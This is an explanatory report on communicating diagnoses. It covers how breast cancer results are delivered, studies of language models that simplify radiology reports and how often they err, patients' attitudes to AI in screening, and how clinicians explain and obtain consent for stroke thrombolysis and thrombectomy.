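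Asking each woman how she wants to receive her result seems better than delaying all results or releasing them all automatically. In Steitz and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents said that a doctor or nurse had explained the reason for the test beforehand. During that conversation, the clinician taking the biopsy could ask whether she wants to read the result as soon as it is ready or hear it from someone first. The clinic would also have to give her a date for the call and keep to it. English services may need to do the same, because patients in the UK can now read radiology reports on the NHS App.

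### Language models that explain reports

Pathologists and radiologists write their reports for other clinicians. In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, most patients had difficulty with the medical terms, and the confusion caused them considerable stress. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can rewrite a report in plain language within seconds, even at night, in many languages and as many times as a woman asks. In GEMINI, 140 of the 10,889 women (1.3%) had recorded language needs, and many more may have struggled with a technical text in English.

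*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. Patients and other lay people rated how well they felt they understood the reports on a five-point scale, averaging 2.16 for the originals and 4.04 for the rewritten versions. The reading level of CT reports fell from university level to one suitable for 11- to 13-year-olds. Of the 508 people who judged the reports, 330 were patients, 57 were other lay people and 121 were clinicians.

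There is less evidence on empathy and trust. In three studies, patients gave the rewritten reports an average of 3.61 out of 5 for empathy, but they did not rate the originals. In the only study of trust, 32 patients trusted the radiologists' reports slightly more than the rewritten ones (4.48 against 4.09).

About 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained an error. In the two studies that counted clinically significant errors, the rate was 0.9%. At that rate, if a service sent unchecked summaries to all 68,664 women referred for further tests in England in a year, about 620 summaries would contain a clinically significant error. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* notes that changing the side, measurements or suspicion category in a breast report could falsely reassure a woman or delay her care. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer models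 will probably make fewer mistakes, as clinicians rated GPT-4's summaries clearly more accurate than GPT-3.5's (4.77 against 4.09).

The most relevant trial for breast care took place at two hospitals in Milan. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, had ChatGPT-4 shorten ten mammography and ultrasound reports to 50 words each. The reports ranged from normal to highly suspicious of cancer. The researchers then asked 314 patients to compare the summaries with the radiologists' reports, without saying which was which:

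| Patients' judgements | Radiologist's report | ChatGPT-4's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Rated 4 or 5 for comprehensibility | 40.4% | 68.1% |
| Rated 4 or 5 for empathy | 33.7% | 51.2% |

The preference was almost as strong for the reports most suspicious of cancer (62.4%). These were real patients, but the sample reports were not their own, and a woman may read a calm summary quite differently when the probable cancer is hers. The comparison also favoured the software, because the radiologists had written for colleagues while ChatGPT-4 had instructions to simplify. To find out whether software explains a result better than a clinician does, researchers would have to compare its summary with what a clinician tells or writes to the patient.

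Twenty physicians also judged the summaries and considered them potentially misleading in 21 of 200 ratings (10.5%). The published total doesn't show whether those 21 ratings were spread across all ten summaries or concentrated in one or two. The physicians found no summary that gave the wrong suspicion category or omitted the side. They preferred the radiologist's version for themselves in 74% of ratings, but thought the software's was better for patients in 81%.

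How well people feel they understand a report can differ from how well they actually understand it. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either an original brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT, then tested their understanding. The group that read the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7, and the group that read the original scored 5.61. This gain is real but very small, far smaller than the ratings in the other studies would suggest. Anxiety was the same in both groups.

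These participants were online workers paid 25 cents each, not patients. More than 80% had a degree, so most could follow the original fairly well. Patients who find reading harder might benefit much more. Participants who understood the report better also tended to be slightly more anxious. Clearer language may sometimes cause anxiety by making a worrying finding plain, but this correlation doesn't prove that it did.

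Patients in small studies mostly found the software's versions clearer. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients found the summaries more readable, and those who read about a simple case trusted them as much as the originals. Of the 41 men with prostate cancer in *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, 37 agreed that the software's report was well structured and easy to follow. Neither study used the patients' own results. In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, patients received their own surgical reports alongside versions simplified by GPT-4. They understood their operations and the risks better, but clinical experts who checked the texts raised concerns.

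The evidence is good enough to offer a woman a checked summary alongside the conversation and the original report. Checking need not take too much of clinicians' time for breast cancer diagnoses, although Alabed and colleagues warn that it might in general. At two minutes each, checking summaries for all 16,677 women whose cancer the English programme found in 2023–24 would have taken about 560 hours, and the clinician who is about to see the woman has to read her report anyway. The evidence does not yet support sending a woman a cancer diagnosis explained only by software, because none of the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed evaluated such summaries in routine care.

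### Which reasons for a human hold up

The need to examine the woman is the reason with the firmest evidence, because only the tests at the clinic can show whether she has cancer. It supports having clinicians at the assessment clinic, but the person who examines her or takes the biopsy need not be the one who gives her the result.

The video experiments show that kind words can calm people, but they don't show that clinicians notice who needs them. Suresh and colleagues found that patients who were already anxious were the most likely to become more anxious after seeing a result. A clinic could identify many of these patients beforehand by asking, and software could ask equally well. A clinician in the room can also see that a woman has stopped listening and pause, which is probably valuable, although none of these studies measured it. The stronger argument for having a clinician present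 is ethical, since many people would think it wrong to leave a woman alone with a cancer diagnosis even if company made no difference to her score on an anxiety questionnaire.

Arranging care matters because a result is of little use to a woman who does not get the next appointment. In Steitz and colleagues' survey, 12.6% of respondents who had reviewed results said no health professional had ever contacted them about it. That could be disastrous after a positive biopsy, though it may not matter after a normal blood test. Magni and colleagues cite research that links poor understanding of mammogram results to missed follow-up. Software can book appointments and send reminders, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinic, but someone still has to find the woman who neither opens the messages nor turns up. The evidence therefore supports making a named person responsible for each woman's care,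 though that person can leave some tasks to software.

Responsibility for the decision is a matter of law and ethics. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of a treatment's material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A surgeon who offered the woman with the 15 mm tumour only a mastectomy could breach this duty, even if software had sent her an excellent summary of her scan. The ruling concerns advice about treatment, so it does not require a doctor to deliver the biopsy result in person or forbid a clinic to use software to help explain it.

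The ethical claim goes further than the legal duty. If the result was wrong, the woman may want someone to explain what happened and apologise. The review *Bridging Pixels and Practice* reports that women worry about who is accountable for diagnostic errors involving AI. A hospital could meet this claim by naming a clinician who answers for the service's decisions. That clinician would need enough authority to change how the service uses the software, because otherwise they could apologise but do nothing to prevent the next mistake.

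### What women think about software reading their scans

Most women in most surveys accept software that works with a radiologist, but fewer accept it alone. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 survey of 1,534 patients at a clinic for people with breast symptoms. In the survey, 61% agreed to have both a radiologist and software read their mammogram, and 66.9% disagreed with software as the only reader. Even if the software were more accurate, 66.1% would want a radiologist to review the images.

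The last figure may include two groups of patients. Some may have doubted that software could be more accurate, and good trial results might change their minds. Others may want a person to look at their images however accurate the software is, as they might want a person to judge them in court, and better evidence about the software would not change that. We cannot tell from the survey how many patients were in each group.

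Attitudes also vary by country. According to *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, Swedish women strongly supported AI reading mammograms, either alone or with a doctor, though they trusted a doctor working with AI most. Women in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy were less supportive of AI working alone. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most women wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

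The Serbian paper also describes a British survey in which women of screening age most supported using software as a reading aid or to replace one reader, and least supported using it for triage. Yet triage has the strongest trial evidence so far, from MASAI. The women may have supported triage less because it is harder to explain in a survey question.

Surveys may also overstate support, because more educated women tend to be more favourable and are often overrepresented. Two-thirds of the 518 participants in the American survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) had at least a college degree.

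Far fewer women refuse AI software when a screening service introduces it than express doubts about it in surveys. Only 93 women (0.5%) opted out of GEMINI, and fewer than 0.2% opted out of MASAI. Radiologists still read every mammogram in both studies, which many women find reassuring. Opting out also requires a woman to read the information, understand it and act on it. A low opt-out rate shows that few women objected strongly enough to do this, but it is poor evidence that the others agreed.

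### Telling women about the software's part

Women can object only if they know about the software. NHS Grampian changed its invitation letter for GEMINI and sent an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out. Before EDITH, in which women can also opt out, the investigators surveyed the public through the charity Breast Cancer Now's web page, *A survey about using AI in breast cancer screening*, to find out whether people would accept the use of their mammograms without individual consent.

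GEMINI's clinicians also told women about the software later, when it had affected their care. De Vries and colleagues report that, at the return consultation, a clinician told each woman recalled after the extra review that the software had detected an area that needed further evaluation. This was honest and gave her a chance to ask questions. She should also hear that senior readers had reviewed the area and agreed she needed tests, because otherwise she might think a machine alone had recalled her. It would help to add that about one in five women recalled this way had cancer. De Vries and colleagues do not report how the women reacted, so there is no evidence yet on whether the explanation reassured or worried them.

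They also don't describe any such conversation with the women whose 1,290 flags senior readers dismissed. There is a case for telling these women, because a dismissed flag still gives some information about cancer risk. In London, the women whom arbitrators sent back to routine screening were nearly twice as likely as the average woman in the study to be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. If a hospital stores the software's marks with the images, a woman might also later find one in her records and wonder why nobody had told her.

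But about 97 in 100 of those London women had no cancer diagnosed in that time. Telling a woman about a dismissed flag could make her anxious for three years without giving her anything to do about it. For now, a service could explain in its invitation that the software flags many healthy women and that readers dismiss most of these flags. It could then answer truthfully if a woman asks about her own. If the service began offering women with dismissed flags an MRI scan or an earlier mammogram, it would have to tell each of them why.

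## Explaining a stroke and agreeing treatment within minutes

A stroke patient's family may have only minutes to decide on treatment, because brain tissue dies in the meantime, whereas a woman with breast cancer can usually take days or weeks to choose an operation. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each ten-minute delay in thrombolysis means about one fewer patient in every 100 treated will live independently. NHS England's estimate of the harm from delay is about half as large. On these estimates, a three-minute conversation would do very little harm, but waiting 40 minutes for a relative to arrive would mean that between two and four fewer patients in 100 make a good recovery.

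Most stroke patients never have this conversation. SSNAP's *State of the Nation 2025* (2026), a summary of the stroke audit for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, reports a median of 4 hours and 11 minutes from first symptoms to arrival at hospital. A patient who arrives at the median time has 19 minutes left of the usual 4.5-hour limit for thrombolysis. Only 12.2% of patients had thrombolysis and 4.4% had thrombectomy.

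Suppose the man of 70 who dropped his cup reaches hospital with his daughter within an hour. He cannot speak or move his right arm. The plain CT shows no bleeding, and his daughter says he takes no blood thinner. The doctor recommends thrombolysis.

### What his daughter needs to know

The best figures come from the Stroke Thrombolysis Trialists' Collaboration, which pooled nine trials of alteplase with 6,756 patients. Of those treated within three hours, 32.9% recovered with little or no disability, compared with 23.1% of those who did not get the drug. Between three and 4.5 hours, the figures were 35.3% and 30.1%. Across all treatment times, 6.8% of patients given alteplase had a serious brain bleed, compared with 1.3% of the others. Within a week, 2.7% of patients given alteplase had died of a brain bleed, compared with 0.4% of the others. *Controversies in Thrombolysis* quotes the collaboration's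 conclusion that the benefit within 4.5 hours does not depend on age or stroke severity.

Many hospitals now use tenecteplase, which is quicker to give. In a Canadian trial described in *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions*, serious bleeding within 24 hours affected 3.4% of patients given tenecteplase and 3.2% of those given alteplase. These rates are lower than in the pooled trials partly because researchers define a serious bleed in different ways. The doctor could put all this to the daughter in under two minutes:

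| What she needs to know | Possible words |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis | "Your father is having a stroke. A clot is probably blocking the blood supply to part of his brain. The scan shows no bleeding." |
| The benefit | "We can give him a drug to dissolve the clot. Of 100 people treated this early, about 33 recover with little or no disability. Without the drug, about 23 do." |
| The risk | "The drug can cause bleeding in the brain. That happens seriously in 3 to 7 people in 100, and up to 3 die of it." |
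| The alternative | "We can look after him on the stroke unit without the drug. Serious bleeding would be less likely, but so would a good recovery." |
| The uncertainty | "I can't tell you which group he will be in. I recommend the drug, and it works better the sooner we start." |

She might subtract the bleeds from the benefit and conclude that the drug helps only a few people. That would count the harm twice, because the figure of 33 good recoveries already takes the bleeds into account. A patient who dies of a bleed is among the 67 who did not recover well.

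Relative figures would mislead her more. From the same results, a doctor could truthfully say that the drug makes a good recovery "42% more likely", which sounds excellent, or that it makes a serious bleed "five times as likely", which sounds dangerous.

Words such as "small" and "rare" can also mislead. A training page from the charity Chest Heart & Stroke Scotland (CHSS) suggests telling families that bleeding "may rarely be very severe or fatal". European medicine leaflets use "rare" for a side effect in fewer than one in 1,000 people, but fatal bleeding in the pooled trials occurred at more than 20 times that rate. In a British project described in *Communication of benefit and risk with patients*, researchers replaced words such as "small" and "massive" in their leaflets with percentages or proportions. But CHSS is right that staff should avoid long discussions while the patient waits.

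The daughter also has information the doctor needs. The current American guideline does not recommend thrombolysis for a mild, non-disabling stroke. In one trial it cites, 78% of such patients had a good outcome with alteplase and 81% with aspirin. But Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that the same problem can disable one person and not another. A patient with a weak leg may score only 2 on the stroke scale and still be unable to walk. If the man had only a clumsy hand, the doctor would need to know whether his job requires fine hand movements, as watch repair does.

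### Adding thrombectomy

The doctor should not delay the drug for the angiogram. If the angiogram then shows a clot in a large artery, the doctor has a second decision to explain, whether to remove the clot by thrombectomy. A Scottish leaflet, CHSS's *Information for patients re acute treatment including thrombectomy* (2020), compares thrombectomy to "Dyno-Rod", a drain-clearing company, a comparison many British families would understand at once.

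*Safety and Efficacy of Solitaire Stent Thrombectomy* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues) pooled trials of one thrombectomy device with 787 patients, most of whom also had thrombolysis. Doctors needed to treat 4.25 patients for one more to become independent (interval 3.29 to 5.99). A doctor can tell the daughter that, with thrombectomy, about 24 more people in 100 will be able to look after themselves (plausible range 17 to 30). This figure is not directly comparable with the 10 in 100 for thrombolysis, because "independent" includes people with some lasting disability.

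She should also hear that the procedure can damage an artery or cause bleeding, that it sometimes fails to reopen the artery, and that her father may have to travel to another hospital. The American guideline advises against waiting to see whether the drug works, so the ambulance may leave while she is still taking this in.

### When the patient cannot decide

A man who cannot speak after a stroke may still understand what he is told and be able to decide about treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to assume that he can decide unless they establish otherwise. He needs to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate his decision by any means he can, such as nodding or squeezing the doctor's hand.

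If he lacks capacity, the doctor decides in his best interests. The doctor must consider his known wishes, feelings and values, and consult people close to him where feasible. His daughter cannot consent or refuse for him unless he has given her a lasting power of attorney for health decisions. If he made a valid advance decision refusing this treatment, the doctor must respect it. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws.

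The doctor should therefore ask her, "What would he want?" rather than "Do you want us to give it?" The first question reflects the law in England and Wales and does not leave her feeling responsible if he bleeds. Li and colleagues cite research in which up to 56.4% of relatives making this decision were severely conflicted about it.

In the United States, a legally authorised representative can consent on the patient's behalf, and state law determines who qualifies. If the patient cannot consent and no representative is immediately available, treating an eligible adult with a disabling stroke is justified under the guideline. Schuster, Essig and colleagues (2023) report in *Ability of patients with acute ischemic stroke to recall given information* that German law also requires doctors to explain a treatment and its risks, but does not require them to obtain consent in an emergency that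 cannot wait.

Hospitals apply these rules unevenly. Under a protocol from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust in England, the consultant discusses the benefits and the risk of bleeding with the patient to obtain consent. The British project that put percentages in its leaflets sought a signed form first, then witnessed spoken consent, then a relative's assent, and used a waiver as the last resort. The review *Informed consent practices for acute stroke therapy* (2024) reports that the share who always require consent for thrombolysis ranges from 21% to 37%.

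In the survey *Practice variation in the informed consent procedure for thrombolysis*, clinicians' most common reason for seeking consent was to warn patients about severe complications. Their most common reason for not seeking it was that thrombolysis is a standard treatment of proven benefit. That is a good reason to recommend the drug but a poor reason not to ask a patient who can answer, because an average benefit does not show that a particular patient accepts the risk.

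Waiting for consent can do more harm than treating without it. *Legal medicine implications in fibrinolytic therapy of acute ischemic stroke* describes a patient who lost the chance of thrombolysis because the doctors waited for the family. It also notes that complaints in emergency stroke care arise most often from failures to act. In *Analysis of Thrombolysis Process for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, clinicians in Nova Scotia, Canada, reported that substitute decision-makers can be hard to find at some times of day. A hospital can reduce the delay by having one person phone relatives while others scan the patient and prepare the drug.

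Relatives do not usually seem to resent being asked to decide for a patient. *Emergency Consent* reports interviews with 84 people about stroke trials. Of these, 82% had answered on a patient's behalf, and only 16% would have preferred not to be asked. But the interviews took place nearly two years later on average, and they concerned consent to research, which may feel different from choosing a treatment.

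### What patients and relatives remember

Schuster and colleagues tested how much people remember from the conversation. At nine German stroke centres, doctors went through a list of 20 facts about thrombolysis, usually in about three minutes. About an hour later, 93 patients who had received the drug recalled a median of 55% of the facts. The median was 70% for the 23 relatives in the study, and also for 40 patients who could not have thrombolysis and heard the same facts about two days after their stroke.

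| Fact | Patients treated at once | Patients told days later |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis was a stroke | 91% | 98% |
| It was an emergency | 78% | 79% |
| Bleeding could disable or kill | 44% | 78% |
| How often bleeding happens | 21% | 43% |
| How often a severe allergic reaction happens | 15% | 39% |

The treated patients remembered that they were having a stroke and that it was urgent, but most forgot the drug's main danger. Their doctors spent less time with them than with the patients who heard the facts later, so the emergency may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. All the patients had been judged able to consent, and most had mild strokes, so people with severe strokes would probably remember less.

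A patient may understand a fact when deciding and forget it an hour later. Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone who can retain information only briefly may still be able to make the decision. Patients may not reveal their confusion, and at least half of those treated immediately asked no questions, so the doctor could check understanding at the time by asking the patient or relative to repeat the main benefit and risk in their own words. This takes a few seconds.

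In a study of video consultations, *Variability in the Perception of Informed Consent for IV-tPA during Telestroke Consultation*, consent took an average of 2.7 minutes and came from the family in half the cases. Understanding was acceptable in 11 of 14 cases, which is encouraging for such a short conversation, but the sample is too small to show how often understanding falls short.

Staff should repeat the explanation the next day, when it no longer delays treatment. Patients may want to know why they received a dangerous drug, especially if they had a bleed or cannot remember agreeing to it.

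### Decision aids in an emergency

Li and colleagues found nine decision aids for thrombolysis, including diagrams, manuals, a video and computer programs. In a Taiwanese study, families watched a five-minute animation, and the time from arrival to treatment fell from 93 to 57 minutes. The time saving seems odd because the video is longer than the usual conversation, although staff can prepare the drug while it plays. But the study compared only 18 patients before the hospital introduced the animation with 14 afterwards, and the hospital reorganised its stroke care at the same time.

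Another aid, a manual, presents the benefits first and the risks and costs last. More families agreed to treatment when it was used, but that does not show they made better decisions, since hiding the risks would probably also increase agreement. The manual failed many of the quality standards that Li and colleagues applied. They conclude that none of the nine aids has been shown to work independently of other changes, and that few help people consider what matters to the patient.

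*Development of a computerised decision aid for thrombolysis in acute stroke care* (Flynn, Nesbitt and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPASS, a British program that uses 13 patient characteristics to estimate the patient's chances of independence, dependence, death and serious bleeding, with and without thrombolysis. According to *Risky business*, a review of ways to communicate predictions, the program's graphics helped patients and relatives understand the benefits and risks. However, only 10 of the 19 clinicians given access to COMPASS used it, for a total of 25 patients.

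A simpler option is a printed card with 100 drawings of people, coloured to show how many recover well with and without the drug. It needs no data entry, and the doctor can point to it while talking.

### A software estimate of the brain that can be saved

Now suppose the man woke up unable to speak, so nobody knows when the stroke began. The American guideline supports thrombolysis within nine hours of the midpoint of his sleep if automated analysis of a perfusion scan shows brain tissue that can still be saved. The software's estimate is then part of the reason for offering the drug at all, and the doctor has to explain that estimate.

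The guideline cites the EXTEND trial, which gave alteplase or a placebo to 225 patients selected by this kind of scan. Of those given alteplase, 35.4% recovered with little or no disability, compared with 29.5% of those given the placebo. Serious bleeding affected about seven patients given alteplase (6.2%) and one given the placebo (0.9%). The difference of about six good recoveries per 100 patients may be an underestimate, because the relative benefit was larger after adjustment for differences between the groups. But 77% of the patients had a blocked large artery, for which doctors would now usually offer thrombectomy.

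All these patients had tissue that appeared salvageable, but nearly two-thirds of those who got the drug did not recover that well, and almost a third of those who got the placebo did. A doctor who shows the daughter a coloured map and says "we can save this part" is promising more than the trial supports. It would be more accurate to say, "The computer estimates that part of his brain is short of blood but still alive. That makes the drug worth trying, but we can't tell from it how well he will recover."

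The opposite mistake is to treat a small salvageable area as proof that nothing can help. The estimate can be wrong and the daughter can't tell when it is, so the doctor should check the scan and compare it with the man's symptoms before showing her the map. If the software produces no result, the doctor should tell her so, because she might otherwise assume that the scan showed no tissue to save.

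### The later conversation about disability

Over the following days, the daughter will want to know whether her father will speak, walk and live at home again. According to the American guideline, almost half of people who survive more than six months after a stroke depend on others for at least one daily activity. That figure covers many kinds of stroke, so it is only a starting point. The doctor can describe a likely outcome, a better one and a worse one, and say when the team will review them. Describing what he might be able to do, such as dress himself or follow a conversation, helps because "moderate disability" may mean little to her.

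A prediction has serious consequences if the family must decide on life-sustaining treatment. After a large stroke, the brain can swell, and surgeons may remove part of the skull to relieve the pressure. The operation can save the patient's life but leave him severely disabled. The daughter's knowledge of her father matters even more for this decision than it did for thrombolysis, because people differ in which disabilities they could live with. NICE has produced decision aids for this operation.

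Software can estimate these outcomes, but not precisely for one person. Li and colleagues report a C-statistic of 0.79 for a British model that predicts how patients will be after three months. This means that, given one patient who later did well and one who did badly, the model would predict a better outcome for the right patient about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A family who hears only "the computer gives him a 20% chance" could easily think the figure is more exact than it is.

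A pessimistic prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a bad outcome and the patient dies, the prediction appears correct. A model trained on records of such patients may then predict bad outcomes too confidently for others.

The American web program Understanding Stroke is designed for relatives facing these decisions. It shows predicted outcomes at three months, lets users choose whether to see the numbers, and includes questions about which life situations the patient would accept. Researchers have tested its usability and run a pilot with 50 relatives, half of whom used it, but they have not shown that it improves decisions.

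Li and colleagues found no study in which software replaced a clinician in delivering the news of a stroke or discussing thrombolysis. They mention artificial intelligence only as a future possibility, for example to detect stress in a relative's face and voice or to show what life with a disability might be like. Their review covered only decision aids for thrombolysis, so it could have missed studies in which software discussed thrombectomy or, later, prognosis.
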